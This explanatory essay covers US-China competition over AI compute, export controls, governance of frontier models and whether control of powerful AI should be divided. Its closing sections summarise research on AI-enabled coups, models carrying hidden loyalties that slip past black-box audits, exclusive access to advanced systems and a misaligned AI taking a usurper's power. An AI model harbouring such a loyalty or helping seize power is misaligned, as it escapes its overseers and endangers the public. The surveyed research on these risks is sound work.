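# Competition Between States for AI Leadership, and Whether Control of Powerful AI Should Be Divided

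## Who builds powerful AI and what controlling it means

Governments and companies, above all in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some also aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. People who study the competition disagree about whether one government or company should control such systems or several parties should divide control. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence" as its name for AI of every sort, so an official notice about "super intelligence" may concern ordinary computer chips.

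### Models, weights and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train one by running an enormous quantity of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, which software changes little by little to improve the network's output. The final numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret, while some developers, many of them Chinese, publish theirs for anyone to download.

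Compute is the computing power used to train models and to run finished models for users (inference). It comes chiefly from specialised chips in data centres. Controlling compute is very different from controlling weights, because a data centre is a large building full of scarce hardware, whereas a thief can secretly copy weights and leave the original in place.

The price of that hardware keeps the field small. Epoch AI, a research group, measures compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for the end of 2025 of about 1.7 million H100s for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The margins are wide (Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. OpenAI's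 machines drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it disclosed $417 billion in future leases of compute and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the same filing by a writer on AI, puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

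Few public bodies spend on that scale. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Segal compares the $3.3 billion that Washington put into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. Public money drove nuclear physics, space exploration and the early internet, so governments had first-hand knowledge of those technologies. By contrast, the leading AI companies understand what they are building better than their regulators do.

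China comes second, with about 15% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, compared with 75% for the United States, according to a United Nations scientific panel cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Segal says China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, so talent is probably not holding its developers back. Chips are a likelier constraint. Most Chinese developers are also private companies, but Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command, setting long-term strategy and steering private effort towards it. He thinks it is still an open question in the United States whether firms or the state should govern AI.

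### Where governments can interrupt the supply of compute

Nvidia supplies most of the leading AI chips, but Google held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to the chips Google designs for itself. Most designers of advanced AI chips are American, as are Cadence and Synopsys, which make software that chip designers depend on. This gives the US government its most direct means of controlling who gets advanced chips. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has widened its export controls on American firms' chip sales to China, though not steadily.

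Most chip designers own no factories and send their designs to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy, estimates that TSMC makes 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Taiwan's government has authority over factories in Taiwan, and China, which claims the island, could cut off their output by blockade or war. But the most recent interruption came from the US government. Its export controls cover certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, and on November 19, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules for factories that take Chinese orders.

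Before the change, TSMC could make a Chinese customer's chip without an individual licence if it checked the design and found its computing power below the limits. Now the rules presume that affected customers' advanced chips fall under US control. TSMC has told staff to halt these customers' orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). (The nanometre figure labels a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller is newer, and most leading AI chips use 7 or less.) These customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometre chips, but without the fast memory and advanced packaging that AI chips need. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make that memory, so it is another bottleneck and gives the South Korean government potential leverage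 too.

TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the sole supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. According to MacroPolo, each machine costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build. The Netherlands sets its own export rules for these machines, and the US Congress is considering a bill to override them. According to *Roundup* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the MATCH Act would give the US government 150 days to judge whether allies had adopted comparable restrictions on chipmaking equipment. If an ally had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to that ally's equipment. The bill would also bar ASML from servicing machines it has already sold to Chinese customers, according to Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*. The Dutch trade minister,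 Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the restrictions go "far, far too far". ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 sales to come from China, so the Netherlands has a commercial interest in the dispute as well as an interest in setting its own export rules. American lawmakers hope to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill this December.

The chips end up in data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. A government can deny permits or electricity to data centres in its country. The US government has also found a way to extend its control to data centres abroad. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip may still rent one over the internet in a third country, so the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced in November that it would bring such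 remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) is a law firm's guide to the new rule. Under the rule, anyone exporting advanced chips to any country needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a frontier developer uses. Data centres already serving such customers above that level have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States.

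These interruptions would take effect at very different speeds. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing chips would keep running, and the shortage would build up over years. A halt at TSMC would take effect sooner, but it too would affect only chips not yet made. The data centre is the only place where anyone can stop a model already in use, and for most American models the data centres are in the United States or belong to American companies. Foreign governments can therefore slow the next generation of American AI far more easily than they can disrupt the current one.

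### Six powers over one model

"Control" of an AI system covers at least six separate powers. Building means training the model. Directing means deciding what the developers train it to do, which rules it follows and whom it serves. Using means giving it tasks and keeping the results. Inspecting means examining the model, its training or its safeguards more closely than an ordinary customer can. Stopping means preventing training or switching off a finished model. Profiting means having a claim on the money it earns. One party may hold all six, but for a typical American frontier model, several parties share them unevenly.

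Anthropic, for example, builds the Claude family of models and holds the weights. Managers run the company day to day under a board of directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who will choose that board once the company's shares are on sale. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects and can remove a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither the Trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company, because they can overrule the Trust together with the employees, who get votes on certain limited matters.

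The investors' position is nearly the reverse. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that only one of Anthropic's five classes of stock is for sale to the public. Each share in that class has one vote, and all of them together cannot outvote the founders' 50.1%. Another class, which mainly belongs to the company's strategic business partners, has the same economic rights but no vote except where the law requires one. A partner could hold many billions of dollars' worth of that stock and share in Claude's earnings, yet have no vote to halt a training run it thought reckless.

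Money can also buy influence in other ways. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. A revenue condition gives an investor some influence over the company's commercial choices, but it is much weaker than a right to inspect the model or shut it down.

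Amazon and Google matter more as suppliers of computing hardware. Anthropic owns very little of the hardware it uses and rents the rest from cloud providers. Even SpaceX, whose AI arm competes with Anthropic, rents it some capacity. Cloud companies also sell Claude to their own customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that in such arrangements, a developer may lack operational control over the compute and be unable to move it to research. Anthropic pays for that capacity and also gives up a share of the revenue. A cloud provider therefore profits from Claude and supplies hardware Anthropic needs to build it. The provider could physically stop a good part of Claude's work by cutting off the machines, though its contracts may forbid that. Renting out hardware does not let it decide how Claude behaves.

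The US government can inspect Claude mainly because Anthropic agrees to it. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which developers give federal agencies up to 30 days' access before a release, and it expressly stated that it creates no licensing regime. Tanner and colleagues note that the order gives no purpose for those 30 days beyond identifying which models it covers. A separate federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has had an agreement with Anthropic since 2024. The government's power to stop a model is firmer. Miotti (2026) recounts in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the government used export controls in June 2026 to force two of Anthropic's models out of service. Anthropic now lists government action among the risks to its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt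 revenue, customer relationships* (2026). As a buyer, the government also has some influence over Claude's direction, because a June 2026 presidential memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

A foreign customer, such as a bank in Frankfurt, has the power to use Claude but none of the other five powers. Anthropic or the US government can withdraw even that. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) finds that Anthropic has warned investors that future US rules might bar it from serving customers with links to China, and that Beijing might respond by limiting access to American models. The bank's own government can forbid the use of Claude at home, but it cannot make Anthropic correct a fault or give government experts access to the weights.

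A proposal to "divide control" of AI may therefore concern any of the six powers, and dividing one can leave the others in the same hands. Giving foreign governments non-voting shares in Anthropic would divide only the profits. Foreign inspectors inside its offices would learn a great deal but would still have to persuade someone else to act on it. A joint veto over large training runs would divide the power to stop them, even if the company kept all its profits.

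Two arguments about who should hold these powers conflict. The first is that no single government or company should hold powerful AI, because its holder could gain power that nobody else can check. Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in June 2026, when he called for broad distribution instead of control by a handful of companies or governments. The second is that a rival state in the lead would be worse than one's own side holding too much power, because citizens have some means of restraining their own government and almost none of restraining a foreign one. An American who accepts the second argument will judge any plan to share AI, or to slow it down, by whether it lets China get ahead.

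## How much power a lead in AI could give

Both arguments depend on the assumption that whoever leads in AI will gain a great deal of power over everyone else. If a lead brought only higher sales, a domestic monopoly would be an ordinary antitrust issue, and a Chinese lead in AI would worry Americans about as much as a Chinese lead in electric cars.

A lead is how far one developer or country is ahead of the next. Analysts measure it in capability (what the best models can do), in time (how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's newest) or in compute. A decisive strategic advantage is much stronger than an ordinary lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2014 as a superiority "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", and Tom Davidson uses the same definition in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). The holder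 could dominate the world but may choose not to. Most leads are far smaller than this. A company that has the best model for three months gains customers and its home country gains some prestige, but neither can use that to make a foreign government obey.

### The American lead in late 2026

The US has a large lead over China in AI compute. Tanner and colleagues report the United Nations panel's figures, which put the US share at 75% and China's at 15%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count chips by destination and find that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

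The gap between models is smaller. Epoch AI combines many test results into one capability score, and by that score every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally put the gap at around six months.

Government testers disagree about the trend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI thought the gap was widening. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking skills and found the gap narrowing. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), it put the best open-weight models four to seven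 months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The two bodies then jointly tested a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the latest frontier models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best open-weight model was level on cybersecurity with the top closed models of six or seven months earlier.

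A small difference in AI models' scores can mean a substantial difference in their ability. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap in scores at around 3%, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models averaged 8 points behind closed ones on its own index. That is only about 5% of the leading score, but it is roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and it amounted to a lag of four months.

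The gap between models is surprisingly small compared with the gap in compute. New AI computing capacity doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues, so a country growing at that pace would need about 21 months to multiply its compute by five. The gap between models is smaller partly because American companies divide their compute among several rival developers and use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers also benefit from American models through distillation, which means training a model on answers generated by a more capable one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output to train domestic rivals, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). China also obtains smuggled chips. Stewart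 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth to China through Malaysia.

That help may be shrinking. OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation, and the new US rule on remote access makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent compute abroad. Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but may now delay it until 2027, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) thinks the gap could reach nine months.

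### How a small lead could grow

The main reason to think a seven-month lead could matter is that AI now helps to build AI. If both sides kept moving at a steady pace, the lead would hardly matter. But better models speed up research, which produces still better models, and if this feedback is strong enough, it leads to an intelligence explosion. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that the early stages may already be visible in the work of AI coding agents.

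The best evidence comes from METR, a research group that spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he says the estimates could be wrong.

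Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers. The redactions also show that a leading company is already guarding its methods against imitation.

Chinese developers can use AI assistance too, so it is not obvious that the leader would pull away. But the gap in ability can grow even if the gap in months stays the same. Suppose a follower is six months behind, and research doubles in pace once a developer's models reach a certain level. In the six months after the leader reaches that level, it makes what would once have been twelve months' progress, while the follower makes six. After that both move at the faster pace. The follower is still six months behind, but those six months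 now contain twice as much progress.

Davidson applies similar reasoning to whole economies. He calls his essay speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly. Today, when two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their outputs stays constant. If one starts with 60 units of output and the other with 40, the first remains 1.5 times as large. Davidson thinks AGI could change this because a country could spend its output on more AI and robot workers, which would produce more output to spend on still more workers. Together with the feedback already present in economies, this could make growth rates rise as an economy gets bigger.

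In the simplest version, each side's growth rate is proportional to its own size. With suitable units, this means that

x = x₀ / (1 − x₀t),

where x₀ is an economy's starting size and t is time. Starting sizes of 0.6 and 0.4 give these results:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 2.25 | 69% |
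| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 6 | 86% |

The follower moves along the same curve as the leader, always about 0.83 units of time behind. The leader still ends up six times as large because the curve gets so steep. Just before t = 1.67, the formula makes the leader's economy grow without limit, which no real economy could do, so the example can only describe a period before land, energy or materials run short.

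It also assumes that both sides follow the same equation from the same moment, that size alone determines growth, that neither side attacks the other and, above all, that nothing the leader learns or makes reaches the follower. If everything spilled over immediately, both economies would grow faster, at a rate set by their combined size, and the ratio between them would stay at 1.5. At t = 0.5 the leader would have 1.2 units of output with full sharing and 0.86 without it. A government trying to outgrow the world would have to accept lower output in the short run to gain a larger share of the total.

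### What it would take to outgrow the world

The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If everyone else traded freely with one another, their combined economy would be larger than the American one and would outgrow it. In Davidson's model, a country or trading bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold in the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The comparison works only if the eightfold rise applies to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3, because eight times a quarter is more than total world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

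No country could make advanced chips alone without a severe loss of productivity. Davidson does not think this rules out the leading country ending trade with the rest of the world. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, the leader would keep the same share of world output and could recover quickly once growth became very fast. It could also reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms.

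Davidson takes the spread of technology much more seriously. Followers can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did during their rapid growth in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because AI is most valuable when it has workers, factories and raw materials to direct, and most of those are outside the United States. Davidson imagines American AI teaching German workers to build new robots in German factories. The robots, and much of the knowledge of how to make them, would then be in Germany. To stop this, Washington would have to block profitable sales by its own companies on a huge scale. If that happened, he thinks it would most likely be because the United States and its allies extended their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

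In a reply to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a reader on the forum LessWrong expects much less leakage. The reader argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human employee will know the important secrets, so foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. This is plausible for research methods, but it does less to protect what the leader sells, since customers can still train models on the answers they buy or take a robot apart.

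Even a successful leader might not stay ahead, because its growth would slow when it reached the limits of technology, and others would catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space first, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth.

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and its government would have to not intervene. It would then need more physical capital than everyone else combined, or more than about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled that every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson originally expected physical capital to double about once a year after AGI, which is far too slow for this, but he later wrote that it could double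 faster after an intelligence explosion in software.

### The first AGI project as a world government

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a faster and more political route in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Somebody has to decide what the first AGI will obey, and the obvious candidate is the governing board of the project that builds it. If the developers make the AGI obedient, the board controls it and the systems it builds. A large enough intelligence explosion would then turn AGI into superintelligence before anyone else caught up. With superintelligence, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army of machines, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building superintelligence. The project would in effect be a world government, because even handing power back to others would be its own decision.

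MacAskill and Hadshar present their analysis as work in progress and treat this outcome as one possibility among several, including one in which competitors soon catch up and not much happens. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, how far the project can get without outside suppliers, and who runs it. A private company is the least likely to succeed, because its government has far more force and could take it over. A government project would be harder to restrain, though other countries might threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain unless they received the model weights. An alliance that included those countries would face fewer such threats.

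Many accounts of AI dominance rely on a new military capability. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* describes the possibility of a "wonder weapon" that gets through cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems. AI can already find serious weaknesses in software, but this ability is not exclusive to the leader. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. To gain decisive power, the leader would need to be far more capable than the other side and to act before the other side caught up.

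### Theft, slow adoption and factories

Stealing a model's weights could close the gap faster than distillation, because the thief would not have to repeat any of the research. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), AI policy researcher Miles Brundage considers such theft likely, citing security experts who found that frontier companies were years away from reliably keeping out sophisticated state attackers. The thief would still need enough compute to run and adapt the model. With a fifth of America's compute, China could run far fewer copies, and it would need to steal again when the leader trained a better model. Theft would therefore narrow the gap between the countries' models more than the gap in what each country could do with them.

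A better model also doesn't change an army or an economy by itself. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AGI that has brilliant ideas for drone swarms. People still have to build the factories, settle thousands of details and retrain the forces that will use the drones, and many of them will disagree about how to do it. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, assumes that major economies and militaries would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely. He thinks China might be content to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy it and put it to better use. China has an advantage in the machinery this would take. It installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web.

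These delays would weaken the claim that a few months' lead in software could bring world power. They would matter less if AI could design robots that build more robots, because the leader would then depend less on existing factories and workers. MacAskill and Hadshar's argument holds only if something like this happens quickly. Davidson's could hold even if it takes longer, provided that the follower does not use the extra time to copy everything.

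### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Fearon's main argument in his Perry World House chapter concerns nuclear weapons. He says they were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer weapons than the United States, yet Washington cannot safely invade it or force it to disarm. If AGI made the United States or China richer, that country would face the same problem with the other.

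To escape this, the leader would have to destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike or build an almost perfect defence. For a first strike, it would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores, which the rival could hide among decoys, and hit them all at about the same time. It could never rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate the chance of success. A cyberattack on the rival's command systems might disable them only temporarily, and the rival could protect them by disconnecting more of them from outside networks. A missile shield would have to stop weapons that change course unpredictably, and the rival could get around it by smuggling nuclear devices in by land or sea. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile shield would stop.

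Fearon accepts that AGI could change the military balance. An army with better targeting might seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital, and China might use AGI to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he considers this fanciful. MacAskill and Hadshar, by contrast, think a superintelligence might manoeuvre other countries into compliance without force. Much of the disagreement is about how persuasive or manipulative such a system could be, which nobody has a good way to estimate.

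His countermeasures also take time. A country can hide more launchers or put more submarines to sea if it has years to prepare, but perhaps not if the leader moves from AGI to a working weapon in months. The leader would also need time to build its weapon, which helps the defender. Fearon's argument seems strong against the idea that a modest lead would let the United States or China conquer the other. It applies much less to countries with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed ally. It also does little to rule out Davidson's route, because a nuclear threat can deter an invasion but is hardly credible against a rival whose economy is simply growing faster. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, concludes that the winner of the AGI race will not "rule the world" if deterrence holds, and that if it fails the danger will be grave whoever wins.

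### Evidence that would separate the views

The gap in months is the most popular measure, but it is a poor test of whether a lead is compounding. If American research doubled in pace and Chinese models stayed seven months behind, the gap in ability would have doubled. To keep that gap constant, copying would have to cut the delay to about three and a half months. Researchers would learn more if they had estimates like METR's for several developers, including Chinese ones, and measured the delay alongside the pace.

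The crackdown on distillation and overseas compute will also help show how much China's AI capability depends on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide that capability into what China produces at home and what it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggling, espionage and other means. If GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model arrive late and weak, much of China's recent closeness probably came from the United States, which can widen its lead by cutting off that access. If they arrive a little late and perform well, it will be harder to believe that a leader could keep its advances to itself.

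Evidence for economic dominance would take longer to appear, but it would be hard to miss. Davidson's scenario requires output to double every couple of years, while recent doublings have taken about thirty. Statistics on robots, factories and electricity would show such growth well before one country produced most of the world's output. If growth remained ordinary after two or three years of widespread AGI, that would be strong evidence against his scenario.

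The military question may stay open the longest, because governments keep secret how well they can track submarines, and no one can test a disarming strike without starting a nuclear war. Outsiders may have to infer what governments believe from how they protect their own weapons. If China began moving its missiles more often, building many more of them or looking for ways to deliver warheads without missiles, its leaders would probably have concluded that their deterrent was becoming less secure. They could be wrong, and an American president might still have no confidence that a first strike would work.

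## The argument that no single government or company should hold powerful AI

An American lead in AI might never be large enough to subdue China, yet the same technology could free a president from every restraint inside the United States. A ruler's opponents at home have no army, let alone nuclear weapons. The argument that no single government or company should hold powerful AI covers both dangers. It has five premises:

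1. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers.
2. AI could replace those people, so their refusal would no longer restrain a ruler.
3. No government or company is reliable enough to hold unchecked power.
4. Such power could become permanent.
5. Dividing control would prevent this at an acceptable cost.

The argument is mainly about who can direct, use and stop AI. It applies less to investors who only profit from a model, since they cannot order it to arrest anyone. The argument also assumes that the AI works as intended. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the subject on the forum LessWrong, starts from the case in which AI reliably does what its operators want, so the danger comes from the operators.

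The survey finds few people working on the problem, most of them at Forethought and two smaller groups. Many more people share the worry. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, ranks it among the world's most pressing problems in its article *Extreme power concentration*, despite high uncertainty about its scope and solutions. In Lawfare, a working group of legal and political scholars begins its research agenda from the fact that a few individuals control models that billions of people use. In an essay in Journal of Democracy's *Safeguarding Democracy for the AI Era*, Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl discuss this danger alongside a different one, the collapse of democratic control over key state functions.

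### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on other people to arrest opponents, collect taxes and keep the power stations running. In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Enough legislators got inside to vote it down, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

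The premise is true, but refusal often fails to restrain rulers. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, other commanders obeyed, and he went to prison. Rulers can buy loyalty, punish refusal or pick units with no ties to the crowd.

Research on coups helps explain when refusal works. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper on how AI could undermine civilian control, draws on work by the political scientist Milan Svolik and by Naunihal Singh. Svolik showed that rulers both need and fear their armed forces, because an army strong enough to put down a revolt can also remove the ruler. Singh treats a coup as a problem of coordination, in which officers watch for signs of who is in control and tend to join the side they expect to win. One visible refusal can therefore encourage other officers to refuse,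 while a convincing show of force can draw them to the side that made it.

A plot is also usually safer for the plotters when it needs fewer people. Suppose a plot needs ten people, each 90% likely to go along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 35%. If the plot needs a hundred such people, the chance is about one in 38,000. The true difference is smaller, because real conspirators influence one another and many plots can survive a few refusals.

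### How AI could replace them

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could let a small group seize power. Leaders could replace people with AI that is loyal to them alone. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into AI others use. Or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities nobody else can match.

A president's orders now pass through officers and officials who have sworn to uphold a constitution and may fear prosecution if they break the law. If the government automated much of their work with systems that obey whoever is at the top, each step could be lawful and save money. The danger would become obvious only when the president ordered something illegal, such as postponing an election, and nobody was left in the chain of command to resign, stall or call a journalist. *Liberty by Design*, a work on AI and American democracy, describes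 this readiness to refuse as an unwritten check that automation removes.

A chief executive could do something similar on a smaller scale by replacing researchers, lawyers and security staff with AI that answers to no one else. This would remove the employees most likely to warn the board or the government. The chief executive would then control the company, but would not yet have power over a country.

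Hidden loyalties could provide that power. A model with a hidden loyalty would behave normally in almost all its work but act for whoever it secretly served when it had the chance. Ministries and armed forces might buy it and install it themselves. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the coup report's comparison with human spies and its point that an entire AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. Davidson and his co-authors see leaders inside AI projects as the greatest risk here, ahead of government officials and foreign adversaries. A head of state would need help from a developer's staff unless the government ran its own project. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers planted such loyalties in test models and found that outside auditors seldom detected them, while checks of the training data did so reliably.

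Exclusive access to powerful AI would be dangerous even if the model were not disloyal. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of a next-generation system that nobody outside the company has seen. They would have far better planners and hackers than the government that is supposed to restrain them. A head of state could gain the same advantage by classifying the best model and denying it to the legislature, the courts and the opposition. Hacking would also become more valuable as armies became automated. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker command of it, whereas an attack on an ordinary army would only weaken it.

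AI can already do much of the analysis, programming and paperwork that officials do, so officials may lose the power to stop a plot by refusing to cooperate before soldiers and police do. Replacing soldiers and police would take large numbers of robots, and Fearon's points about slow factories and slow adoption apply to those robots. But a plotter doesn't need to replace a whole army. If officers tend to join the likely winner, a small automated force that holds the capital might be enough to keep the rest of the army in barracks.

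*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* observes that AI increases what a state can do but makes its leader depend on the AI systems and the companies that provide them. Engineers and data-centre operators, rather than soldiers, could then refuse to carry out the leader's orders. But there are far fewer of them, so they are easier to bribe or threaten, and AI may eventually do much of their work too.

The AI itself might also refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, examines the document in which Anthropic tells Claude to refuse such help, even if Anthropic asks for it. If that training worked, every copy of Claude would refuse, whereas no general could expect every soldier in an army to do so. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal from every copy at once. The article also questions whether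 corporate ethics will survive commercial pressure, and blames the way companies are set up more than bad faith.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who used AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power, because the usurper would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to control it. This gives would-be dictators another reason to hesitate. It might stop sensible plotters, but overconfident ones, of whom there have been many in history, would carry on.

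### Whether anyone could be trusted with unchecked power

Critics of a single AGI project have compared it to the One Ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. Most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can criticise them, fire them or take them to court. Someone with overwhelming power would get honest advice less often and could ignore it. They might also convince themselves that terrible acts were necessary for the world's safety. And because such a position would attract people who want power, a trustworthy founder might have a much worse successor. Even if each leader were 95% likely to behave well, the chance that ten in a row did would be only about 60%.

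Some of the people who built the leading AI companies reasoned this way about one another. The political economist Andy Hall, writing in Reason (2026), recalls a 2017 memo in which two OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, urged a third, Elon Musk, against a structure under which he could "become a dictator" if he chose to. They knew Musk well and still did not want to rely on his character, and the public knows far less about the people who run AI companies today.

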